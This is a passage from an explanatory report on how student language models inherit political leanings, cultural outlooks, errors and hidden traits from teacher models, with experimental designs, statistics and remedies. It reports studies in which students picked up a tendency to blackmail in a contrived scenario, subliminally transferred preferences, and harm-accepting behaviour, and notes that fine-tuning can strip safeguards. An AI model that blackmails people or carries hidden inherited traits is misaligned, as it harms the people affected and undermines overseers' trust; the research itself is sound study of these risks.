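The safest approach is to give the judge the relevant source text and ask only whether it supports the claim. The judge then compares two texts instead of relying on its memory, and Goldberg argues that language models can learn to make such comparisons fairly reliably. The judge should still come from a different model family, and a person should check a sample of its decisions, including claims it accepted. Agreement between two judges can't replace a source, because models from different companies can share errors.

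## Testing whether a view came from the teacher

Shared political leanings and errors don't prove that models from different companies learned them from one another. Rozado conjectured that other chat models had picked up their political leanings from ChatGPT, the first chat model to become widely popular, but doubted that this could explain the whole pattern. It would be surprising if every chat model in the 2024 study had trained on ChatGPT's answers, and more surprising still if those answers made up enough of the training data to determine each model's political leanings.

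That is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT is the only cause, though it may still be the cause for some of the models. A developer needs an experiment to find out whether a particular student got a view from its teacher, because several other causes could make the two models' views similar.

### Other explanations for a shared leaning

Most models learn from much the same web text. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests this text is the likely source of the left-leaning answers it found, and takes the small differences between models as a sign of shared training material. But a shared teacher would also make models alike, so we can't tell from their similarity whether a view came from the teacher or the web text.

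Rozado described a version of the web-text explanation that is especially hard to test. A base model could pick up a leaning in pretraining but show it only after fine-tuning has taught it to answer questions. The leaning would then seem to come from fine-tuning even if the fine-tuning data were politically neutral. Rozado also suggested that companies' instructions to the people who write or rate answers could have unintended political effects.

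The leaning is less uniform than some of these explanations imply. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) scored 41 models on highly polarised issues, with positive scores for left-leaning answers. Scores ranged from −0.39 to 1.00, and 12 models came out as centre-right. Google made both Gemma 2 27B, which had the lowest score, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had one of the three highest (0.80). If the two learned from similar web text, something else must explain the difference in their scores.

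A view could also come from preference training, which often uses a scoring model called a reward model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The difference was large on climate change, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes.

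Fulay and colleagues suspected that the opinions of the people who labelled the preference data had influenced the reward models' scores, according to *Identifying Political Bias in AI* in Communications of the ACM. To check, they trained new reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they could find. Eleven of the 12 new models also gave left-leaning statements higher scores. A simple model that used only short word patterns showed a similar bias on just one of the four datasets, so style doesn't seem to explain most of the bias. The researchers did not determine the cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, and it may have written the left-leaning ones in a way that reward models tend to favour.

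A reward model can also get its values from the base model underneath it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The underlying pretrained models already differed in the same way. The study compared words about achievement with words about relationships and did not test political leaning. But if political preferences behave similarly, a leaning that seems to come from preference training may have started in the web text used for pretraining.

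Preference training may also change political stances less than the reward models' scores suggest. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through training, using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, often very early. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed them little, probably because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style. The researchers call these changes minimal, which seems an understatement for climate change, where one preference-training method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and another by 0.20.

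Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* gives similar evidence for one model family. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on most safety tests. The team doesn't extend this finding to other families, and the tests weren't about politics.

Finally, the test itself can make two models' views look similar, for example if both models agree with almost any statement. The language of the test can also affect the answers. In a test described in Communications of the ACM, five open models gave more partisan answers to statements from a German voting guide in German than in English.

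### Four models and one set of prompts

Bhatia and colleagues found that a small Llama 3 model became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, but more supportive of immigration after training on Alpaca. The two datasets also have different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from who wrote the answers.

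To find the teacher's effect, a developer can keep the prompts fixed and compare four models:

1. the starting model, with no further training;
2. the starting model after training on its own answers to the prompts;
3. the starting model after training on teacher A's answers;
4. the starting model after training on teacher B's answers.

Teachers A and B should differ clearly on the view in question. The comparisons then measure different things.

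| Comparison | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|
| Trained on its own answers, against the starting model | The choice of prompts, and the training itself |
| Trained on A's answers, against its own | Learning from another model's answers |
| Trained on A's answers, against B's | Which teacher wrote the answers |

All four models have the same pretraining, so shared web text can't by itself explain a difference between them. The developer should leave out any later preference training or apply the same training to models 2, 3 and 4. All four models should be given the same test, which should include opposing statements in case one teacher has made its student more agreeable. The design can't show where the teacher got its view. If teacher A learned it from the web and passed it on, the student has still inherited it from A.

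Training a model on its own answers can change its biases, as Li and colleagues found with salaries and hiring. Without model 2, which is trained this way, a developer could mistake such a change for the teacher's influence. A base model usually can't write usable answers, so a developer who starts from one needs a substitute to write them, such as the finished assistant from the same family.

If teacher A refuses 300 prompts and the developer deletes only those refusals, the students no longer train on the same prompts. The developer should instead keep a prompt only if every model has given a usable answer to it, much as Tang and Yen did with their science questions. The number of examples and the training settings should also match.

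Two real teachers will still differ in the tone, length and quality of their answers, as well as in politics. If the developer can add the view to a model, it is best to use that model with the view as teacher A and without it as teacher B. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) gives one teacher the trait through a system prompt or a little fine-tuning, and puts the other through the same procedure without the trait.

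Comparing students with the starting model is useful even when there are two teachers, because a teacher can affect a student without making it more like the teacher. In one experiment in *A balloon effect* (2026), one teacher preferred ravens and another preferred snails. The raven teacher's students became slightly less likely to choose ravens, while their probability of choosing snails rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.7. Comparing the two teachers' students with each other would show that the teacher mattered, but only the comparison with the starting model shows that the raven teacher's students moved away from their teacher's preference.

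### What an eight-point difference would show

Suppose a developer finds 400 policy questions on which teachers A and B give opposing answers, and counts how often three models agree with A. The starting model agrees with A on 52% of the questions, the model trained on the starting model's answers on 54%, and the model trained on A's answers on 62%.

If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between the last two models is

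$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{400}} \approx 0.035,$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. The difference of 8 points is 2.3 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. The developer can be fairly confident that training on A's answers moved the student towards A's side, but the size of the shift is very uncertain.

This isn't evidence that the student inherited A's views, because another teacher's answers might have had the same effect. If the model trained on B's answers agrees with A on 61% of the questions, the shift probably has little to do with A's politics. For example, both teachers may have taught the student to answer more decisively, and this student may happen to agree with A more often when it does.

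If the model trained on B's answers gives A's answer on only 47% of the questions, the case for inheritance is much stronger. The two students are then 15 points apart, with an interval of about 8 to 22 points, and each has moved towards its own teacher.

Even then, most of A's view hasn't passed to the student. Teacher A takes its own side on all 400 questions by definition, so the student has moved 8 of the 46 points from the self-trained model to the teacher, or about a sixth. The 62% also doesn't measure the student's general leaning, since the developer chose the questions because the teachers disagree on them.

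All the models answer the same questions, so the developer can get a more precise result by comparing them question by question. Suppose the self-trained model and A's student differ on only 80 of the 400 questions, and A's student matches A on 56 of those while the self-trained model matches A on the other 24. The difference is still 8 points, but its standard error falls to 2.2 points.

A more serious problem is that training the same model twice on the same data can give different results. If the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between two single runs rises from 3.5 to about 5.5, and a difference of 8 points is no longer convincing. Adding more questions doesn't reduce this variation, so the developer should train several students on each set of answers.

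The same calculation applies when a study finds no inheritance. If the difference had been 2 points instead of 8, the interval would have run from about −5 to 9. That result is consistent with no effect, but also with the 8-point shift in the example. The developer would need 1,600 questions to halve the standard error.

### Students of two opposed teachers

Few experiments include all four models. CTGT's finance study came close, but it had no second teacher.

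In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers with different party leanings. To make the teachers, they trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on American survey questions so that some sided more with Democrats and others with Republicans. They made similar pairs of teachers for religion and education.

The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests: puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, multiple-choice exam questions, and school mathematics problems. The researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and Olmo models on these answers and gave them the opinion questions. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority view, a student's agreement with group 1 is

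$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},$$

and the gap is the difference in this score between the students of the two opposed teachers.

The gap was positive for all three student models and all three sets of questions, though the effect was weakest for Qwen3-1.7B. A teacher's preference for one party's views could therefore pass to a student from another model family, even through answers to mathematics problems. The preference also showed up on opinion questions that the teachers hadn't seen in training, so the students had learned something broader than particular survey answers.

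This is stronger evidence about politics than the experiments with owls or attitudes to harm. But the gap is between the two students, so it doesn't show whether both moved towards their teachers or mainly one did. Liu and colleagues also deliberately gave the teachers strong preferences, and an ordinary teacher would probably have less influence.

### How Gemini's traits followed the teacher

Google DeepMind's June 2026 experiment with the base version of Gemini 3 Flash tested traits the teachers already had. The team trained the model on four sets of answers to the same 10,000 Olmo prompts: Olmo's original answers, and one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

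| Trait | Test | Effect of changing only the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt that the year is 2026 | Summarising documents dated 2026, with 800 prompts | Large |
| Blackmail | A contrived scenario in which the model can threaten someone | Large |
| Negative emotion | Repeatedly telling the model that it is wrong | Little difference |

Both blackmail and doubt about the date persisted with training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not with training on Olmo's original ones. Kimi's and GLM's answers gave much the same result as Olmo's, so the effect isn't specific to Olmo's original teachers. Students of teachers with higher scores for these two traits generally had higher scores too, though they doubted the date less often than their teachers and used blackmail more often.

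Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on the teacher. The starting model also seems to matter, because the base version of Gemini expressed more negative emotion than the base version of Olmo after both trained on Olmo data. If the team had tested only this trait, it could have concluded that the choice of teacher was unimportant.

A student may avoid blackmail only because it doesn't notice the opportunity, and Olmo itself almost never noticed it. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed it slightly less often than the other Gemini students. But that student was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice the opportunity, so failing to notice probably doesn't fully explain the blackmail result.

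### Why dropping the suspicious prompts barely helped

To find which answers were responsible, the team then picked out 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on different mixtures of the two sets of answers.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the student still doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
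| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely no |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | Largely no |

Replacing Gemini's answers to about 7% of the prompts removed most of the doubt, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, with 540 prompts for which either answer involved role-play. Google DeepMind's explanation is that Gemini has a general tendency to play roles, and that a student that learns this tendency will also play a blackmailer.

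These small sets of prompts seem to be sufficient for the traits but aren't strictly necessary, although Google DeepMind describes them as both. The student still doubted the date when it had never trained on the date prompts. It probably also learned the doubt from Gemini's other answers, and training on Olmo's answers to the date prompts overrode that doubt.

When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, the student's doubt rose steadily with the share from Gemini. This also suggests the cause is spread over many answers. Increasing blackmail took fewer Gemini answers, and it had more than one source. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which Gemini or Olmo's original teachers had refused, were enough to have this effect.

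If a developer deletes the suspicious examples and the student's view doesn't change, those examples may still have contributed to it, and the teacher may still be responsible. Replacing the answers in those examples with another teacher's is a better test because the student still learns how to respond to the prompts.

The team argues that this isn't subliminal learning, because that usually requires a shared starting model, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different ones. The students' scores also didn't simply match their teachers'. The three traits behaved differently, so the student can't just have learned to be like Gemini in every respect.

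The argument about starting models is reasonable but not conclusive. As Toner told the US Senate, Google distils its Flash models from larger Gemini models. If the base version of Gemini 3 Flash had already learned from a relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two might be similar enough internally for some hidden signals to pass between them. A more ordinary explanation is that thousands of answers contained mild forms of the traits that no filter caught. The experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

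Google DeepMind presents the work as an informal research update with preliminary results. The researchers chose most of the prompt sets by guesswork, and none of the traits is political. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have the base version of Gemini.

An open replication used public models, including the Nemotron student that learned blackmail from Gemma's answers. Dropping the role-play prompts hadn't helped with that student either, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with Qwen's cut the blackmail rate from about 26% to 8.7%. This supports the main finding about replacing answers, although negative emotion did depend on the teacher in the replication. The results for a trait may differ between pairs of models.

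### What an outsider can infer without the training data

Most people who have to judge a model can't retrain it and don't know what it trained on. They usually want to know whether it trained on a particular teacher's answers and whether it got a particular view from those answers. These are separate questions, and evidence on the first is often little help in answering the second.

The best-known clue to a model's teacher is that the model names another company as its maker. This is weak evidence, because chatbot conversations are common on the web, and a developer's pretraining text may include public collections of them such as ShareGPT and WildChat.

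Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the models trained on a teacher's answers sometimes name the teacher's maker, and that a quarter of other models do too. An outsider who first put the chance that a model had trained on the teacher's answers at one in three should raise it to one in two after seeing the model name that maker.

A model that identifies itself correctly may still have an undisclosed teacher. Ai2 removed mentions of other developers from Olmo 3's data, and a developer that wanted to hide a teacher could do the same. Such filtering can leave other inherited traits in place. In the open replication, removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion as before.

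A teacher's habits may be harder to remove from a student model than its name. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a programming model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, with its known teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, though it relied more heavily on some of them. Their detailed patterns of tool use overlapped by only about 20%. An outsider looking for an undisclosed teacher would also have to test unrelated models with the same tools, since the tools limit what any model can do.

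For political views, the most useful questions are those on which the suspected teacher differs from nearly every other model. If the student shares several of these positions, common web text becomes a less likely explanation. Unusual factual errors can help in the same way, especially if the student's base model is public and doesn't make them.

Some developers publish versions of a model from several stages of training. An outsider can then see when a view appeared, as Bhatia and colleagues did with their own models. A view that first appears during supervised fine-tuning may come from a teacher, but it may also have been present earlier in a form the base model couldn't express.

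If no such versions exist, an outsider can collect the suspected teacher's answers, where its terms of use allow it, and run the four-model comparison on a public model. A positive result shows that the teacher's answers can pass on the view, which makes the suspicion more plausible, but the secret model may still have learned the view elsewhere. A negative result doesn't rule out the teacher, because the company may have used different prompts or far more data.

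## Reducing what the student inherits

A developer can reduce what a student inherits by changing the training answers, changing how the student trains on them, or training the student further afterwards. It is usually best to start with the answers, because the other two methods have mostly removed only part of a teacher's influence.

### Changing or mixing teachers

The simplest remedy is to use a teacher with a different starting point from the student's, which works well for traits that pass mainly between models that share one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found that hidden preferences passed much more weakly between different models than between copies of one model, even when they used the student's own probabilities to pick the training examples that carried the preference most strongly.

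Changing the teacher is less effective at reducing a leaning that most teachers share. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested assistants in 14 languages and found that larger models gave more left-libertarian answers, so switching to a stronger teacher could increase the lean. Changing the teacher also cannot remove what the student learned in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset they examined, including those of two older models, Pythia and Falcon.

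Giving up the strongest teacher doesn't have to cost any skill. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, trained a small model, called a router, to choose a teacher for each prompt from a pool of 15 or 19. The router predicts which teacher's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ would get the highest score on

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\text{quality}(y) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

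where the second term measures how probable the student already finds the answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A Qwen student with half a billion parameters averaged 34.1 on six tests with this method, compared with 28.5 when the strongest model wrote everything. The router sent more than 95% of prompts to smaller teachers. It also saves money, since having 20 teachers answer all of 100,000 prompts would take two million answers.

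The study didn't measure political or cultural views. The second term favours answers close to what the student would have written, so it may help preserve the student's existing outlook. A developer who wants to change that outlook could choose teachers by hand for contested prompts and let the router choose the rest.

There is good evidence that mixing in answers from a second teacher reduces what the student inherits, provided that the second teacher lacks the trait. Tang and Yen replaced some of their harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original Qwen3-32B's answers to the same questions. When they replaced half of the answers, the Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm about as often as a student trained on the original teacher alone. The Granite student did so when they replaced three quarters. No mixture significantly changed the students' accuracy. The results on harm avoidance agree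 with Google DeepMind's finding that replacing the suspicious answers worked when deleting them didn't.

Adding teachers at random is much less useful. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained students on answers chosen at random from five models, Llama 2 7B's toxicity score hardly changed (from 71.7 to 70.5) and Mixtral's rose from 65.2 to 72.6. Five teachers that all lean left will produce a left-leaning training set. Using several teachers may still help, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that data from several models preserved more of the variety in a student's output.

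### Answers written by people

Schaffelder and Gatt also studied models' tendency to prefer their own answers when acting as judges. Training on human-written text reduced this tendency most, followed by training on text from several models. But fine-tuning on either kind of text could remove a model's safeguards.

Human answers aren't always better to train on. In *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of questions about products, students trained on answers from Llama 3 and GPT-4o could be more accurate than those trained on crowdworkers' answers. The researchers suggest that the crowdworkers' answers were more variable and noisy. When the right answer is in a supplied document, a model's answers are probably better to train on than a person's.

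It therefore makes sense to have people write answers only for contested and cultural subjects. If these make up 3% of 100,000 prompts and a careful answer takes 20 minutes, writing those 3,000 answers would take 1,000 hours, compared with about 33,000 for the whole set. For cultural subjects, local people should write the questions as well as the answers.

Human writers also have their own views, and a small group can be more one-sided than a model. A developer who hires ten graduates in one capital city to write about religion replaces the teacher model's outlook with theirs.

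### Why rewriting the answers doesn't work

An approach that needs fewer resources is to have another model reword the teacher's answers before the student is trained on them. Tang and Yen tried this with three rewriters and three students. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

To see why the trait survived rewriting, the researchers looked at the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words from those positions were still somewhere in the text, but the rewriter had kept about as many of the other words. However, 63–66% of the words from those positions were still at points where the two teachers disagreed, compared with 6–12% of words picked at random. The rewriter had changed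 the sentences but kept many of the choices that distinguished one teacher from the other. This is consistent with the trait surviving, but it doesn't prove that those words caused it.

Rewriting also added the rewriter's own influence. After training on rewritten answers from the unmodified teacher, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 14.5 percentage points less often than before training when Ministral was the rewriter, and 18.6 points more often when Granite was. The choice of rewriter alone made a difference of 33 points, more than the 28 points between the two versions of this student trained on the opposed teachers' unrewritten answers. A developer who has a second model "clean" a political dataset could easily pass that model's politics on to the student.

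### Keeping the best of several answers

Targeted sampling is a more deliberate way to choose what the student inherits. For each prompt $x$, the developer collects several answers and keeps the one with the highest score on a chosen property $f$:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} f(x,y),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of candidates. For something unwanted, such as toxicity, the developer keeps the lowest score. The method needs only text, so it works with a proprietary teacher, and the property can be anything that a program can score.

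Shimabucoro and colleagues tested it with candidate answers from Llama 2 7B alone and with candidate answers from five models. As a control, they trained other students on answers picked at random from the same candidates. Lexical diversity here means how varied a model's vocabulary is.

| Student and property | Before | One source, random | One source, selected | Five sources, random | Five sources, selected |
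|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral, toxicity | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, lexical diversity | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Mixtral, lexical diversity | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 | 55.9 | 64.2 |

The best results are a 40% fall in toxicity and a 43% rise in diversity. The fall in toxicity is more impressive because it came almost entirely from selecting the answers, as random answers had almost no effect on toxicity. But random answers from Llama raised Mixtral's diversity from 55.5 to 67.7, about half of the total gain.

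The toxicity result also comes from a favourable test, because the training and test prompts were from the same collection of sentence openings. It doesn't show how the students would behave in ordinary conversation. And a low toxicity score doesn't always mean a good answer. In one published example, the less toxic student refused to continue an angry rant about politics. The researchers warn that selecting for one property can change others that nobody is monitoring.

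The main drawback is that the teacher has to write extra answers, and adding more doesn't always help. Going from 5 to 25 candidates per prompt increased the gain in diversity but not the gain in length. No number of candidates will help if the teacher never writes the kind of answer the developer wants.

### Whether a score for political balance could serve

Toxicity is easy to score one answer at a time. Political balance isn't, because an answer about a Democratic policy may look fair until someone compares it with the answer about a Republican one. A workable score therefore has to look at matched pairs. If $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts and $g$ rates an answer's depth and sympathy, the developer would keep the two answers with the smallest difference

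$$\lvert g(x,y) - g(x',y')\rvert.$$

Four candidate answers to each prompt in a pair give 16 combinations to choose from. Two refusals would match perfectly, so the developer also needs a minimum standard of helpfulness.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes closest to this, though it uses the score to reward the model in training rather than to filter a teacher's answers. The researchers listed ways to favour one side without taking a position, such as hedging only some claims, moralising about only one side, or asking one side for more proof. One judge model compares the rhetoric of the two answers, and another compares how fully they engage with the request. The trained model did better on both measures than every frontier model in the comparison. It stayed helpful, and the improvement carried over to a separate set of tests.

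So training a model to raise a balance score can change it. It is harder to tell whether the result is balanced, because the same list of faults defined both the reward and the main test. Someone who thinks one side of a dispute really needs more proof would reject part of that list.

Other researchers take their standard from an AI company. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 2,000 questions about contested American issues and labelled the wording of each as left, right or neutral. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used Anthropic's paired prompts to measure even-handedness and wrote 3,240 new pairs in Anthropic's categories. Both choices are convenient, but if many developers make them, a few companies' ideas of the political centre will end up in other people's models. Those ideas are also American, so a student model meant for Brazil or India needs different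 pairs.

No one can set such a score from a neutral position. A developer can at least publish the scoring rules, have people from opposing sides grade a sample, and test the student with a measure that wasn't used to choose the answers.

### Warnings, masks and an added loss

If the answers have to stay as they are, the developer can change how the student trains on them. Li and colleagues tried three methods on the biased biographies and survey answers that their models had written:

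- The token method puts a warning in front of each synthetic text, such as "The following text may contain bias."
- The mask method replaces words like "Arabic" with a placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they".
- The loss method penalises the student when its internal representations of real and synthetic text differ on average.

If $\phi$ is the list of numbers by which the model represents a prompt and its answer, the added penalty in the loss method is

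$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\phi(x,y)]\big)^2.$$

All three methods recovered some of the accuracy that the model had lost on women's biographies, and the warning generally worked best there. The loss method worked best on salary and hiring recommendations. Masking was the weakest for gender, probably because it removes useful context and leaves subtler patterns in place. None of the methods worked well when the bias came from Llama answering survey questions as a person from a named culture. In that case, the real and synthetic examples differed only in their answers to the same questions.

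Another weakness of the loss method for political data is that it compares only averages. A synthetic set of strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing answers could have the same average as a set of moderate ones. The method also treats the real data as the standard, so the student inherits whatever slant that data has. Nobody knows whether any of the three methods would work as well on a separate teacher's answers.

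### Leaving out the words on which teachers differ

Tang and Yen targeted the teacher's influence more directly by excluding from the training loss the 2% of positions where the two teachers differed. They left the answers intact, so the student still received those words as input but was not trained to predict them.

This narrowed the gap between the two teachers' students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of other positions didn't help, and the students' accuracy on held-out questions didn't change significantly.

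For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap narrowed almost entirely because the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm less often. The student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 31% of scenarios before and 32% after, so the method barely improved the student that needed correcting.

It is also hard to use. The developer needs a second teacher with the opposite trait and has to know what both teachers would write at every position, information that proprietary services rarely provide.

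### Holding the student close to its starting point

When teacher and student share a starting model, the developer can penalise the student for moving away from it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, call their version liminal training. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{start}} \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

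where the second term measures how far the student's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

Five models were trained on worked mathematics solutions from teacher models with a favourite animal. Ordinary training raised the probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. The average gain in mathematics was 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, although Llama 3 8B's gain was about 7 points smaller with liminal training. Liminal training was more consistent than rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. Applying its penalty only late in training worked less well, since the student had already begun to pick up the trait.

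These figures are averages over the whole of training, which suits a method that is strictest at the start. They also seem to conflict with the finding by Feng and colleagues that limiting how much a model changes can strengthen an inherited preference. This may be because Feng and colleagues restricted changes to the model's parameters, while liminal training restricts changes to its output, but that explanation needs a direct test.

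A developer who already knows which trait to look for can use a narrower penalty. Liu and colleagues measured the direction in which a teacher's system prompt shifts the student's probabilities, then penalised the student only when it moved too far in that direction. The share of malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task. For unknown traits, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to identify them from changes in the student's parameters and tests it on seven tasks. Like liminal training, this method is meant for teachers and students that share a starting model.

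Such penalties preserve the starting model's outlook along with everything else. If that model already had the unwanted leaning, they won't remove it.

### Training the student again

The last option is to correct the student after it has learned from the teacher. Tang and Yen compared ordinary fine-tuning on safety answers with preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm, and includes the earlier remedies for comparison.

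| Remedy | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 28% |
| Half of the answers from the original teacher | 47% | 38% |
| Three quarters from the original teacher | 49% | 47% |
| Excluding the words on which the teachers differ | 32% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers | 3% | 4% |
| Preference training on 5,000 general safety pairs | 39% | 66% |
| Preference training on 5,000 pairs like the test | 39% | 55% |
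| For comparison: a student of the original teacher only | 46% | 45% |

Fine-tuning on safety answers backfired, making the students less accurate and more willing to follow harmful requests. A developer who looked only at the gap between students would have missed this, because the original teacher's students fell to similarly low levels and the gap almost disappeared.

Preference training reduced the teacher's effect but didn't eliminate it. After the same general safety training, the original teacher's students were still ahead by 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B (down from 15) and by 7 for Granite (down from 17). The training also caused some excess caution. When only property was at risk, the Granite student made the practical choice 75% of the time, down from 93%.

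Preference training for political views would need pairs of answers that express different views. Most pairs in the popular datasets that Bhatia and colleagues tested do not.

### Whose outlook the correction brings in

To correct a student, a person or model has to decide what it should answer instead. GPT-5.6 decided this for Tang and Yen's last set of pairs. In one scenario, the preferred answer accepts $35,000 of damage to a pump so that a delivery can leave on time. The student learns this judgement, which many managers would share but some would not.

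The best-known political correction is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to remove its censorship. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and Perplexity then built a classifier to find real users' questions about them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company collected 40,000 prompts in several languages, along with factual answers.

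Naseh and colleagues found that R1 1776 gave no censored answers to the 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored. Perplexity reports that the model did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

The retraining may have made R1 1776 less accurate on the sensitive subjects themselves. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to GPT-4.1, Qin was not a student leader there and only signed the manifesto. The retraining may have taught the model to answer confidently on subjects it knew little about, much as training on unfamiliar facts did in experiments by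 Gekhman and colleagues. But both judges were OpenAI models and chose between two answers without a source to check them against, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

The errors about Qin make a dissident's life more heroic than it was, so the correction may have introduced its own slant, though one example isn't enough to tell. The list of 300 topics covers what Beijing censors, so a model corrected with it may still avoid or slant subjects that are sensitive elsewhere. Most universities also can't afford to retrain a model of this size (671 billion parameters).

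### Matching the remedy to the problem

The table pairs each kind of inheritance with the remedy that has the best evidence so far. Most of the evidence comes from one or two experiments, so the developer should test the student again after any correction, including on subjects that the correction didn't cover.

| What the student has picked up | Remedy with the best evidence | How good the evidence is |
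|---|---|---|
| A political leaning | Reward equal treatment of matched pairs | Beat every frontier model tested, but on the researchers' own definition of balance |
| A foreign cultural outlook | Collect questions from local people, and local answers where possible | Local questions gave AceGPT its best cultural score, with other things not held fixed |
| Censorship of known subjects | Retrain on full answers about those subjects | No censored answers to 10,030 prompts, with a possible loss of accuracy |
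| A trait spread through unrelated answers | Replace half to three quarters of the answers with those of a teacher without the trait | Tang and Yen restored normal behaviour in two students without a significant loss of accuracy |
| A hidden trait from a teacher with the same starting model | Use a teacher with another starting model, or penalise early drift | Consistent for artificial preferences, untested for political views |
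| Toxic language | Targeted sampling | Up to 40% lower, on prompts similar to those used in training |
| Gender stereotypes | A warning or an added loss, depending on the task | Mixed results, and only for models trained on their own text |
| Copied factual errors | Check and correct the answers before training | Follows from how training works, with no direct measurement |
| Confident guesses | Train on "I don't know" where the starting model lacks the fact | Far fewer wrong answers and somewhat fewer right ones, in one model |

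## Effects when many models share a teacher

When many developers train on the same teacher's answers, someone who checks one model's answer against two others may get the same mistake three times and take the agreement as confirmation.

### How a shared teacher changes the odds

Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in a thousand ($0.1^3$). If they copied all their errors from one teacher, all three are wrong on one question in ten.

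In a more realistic, intermediate case, the three models might copy the same errors on 6% of the questions and each make its own errors on another 4%.

| Source of the errors | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 6 points copied from one teacher, 4 independent | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| All copied from one teacher | 10% | 10% |

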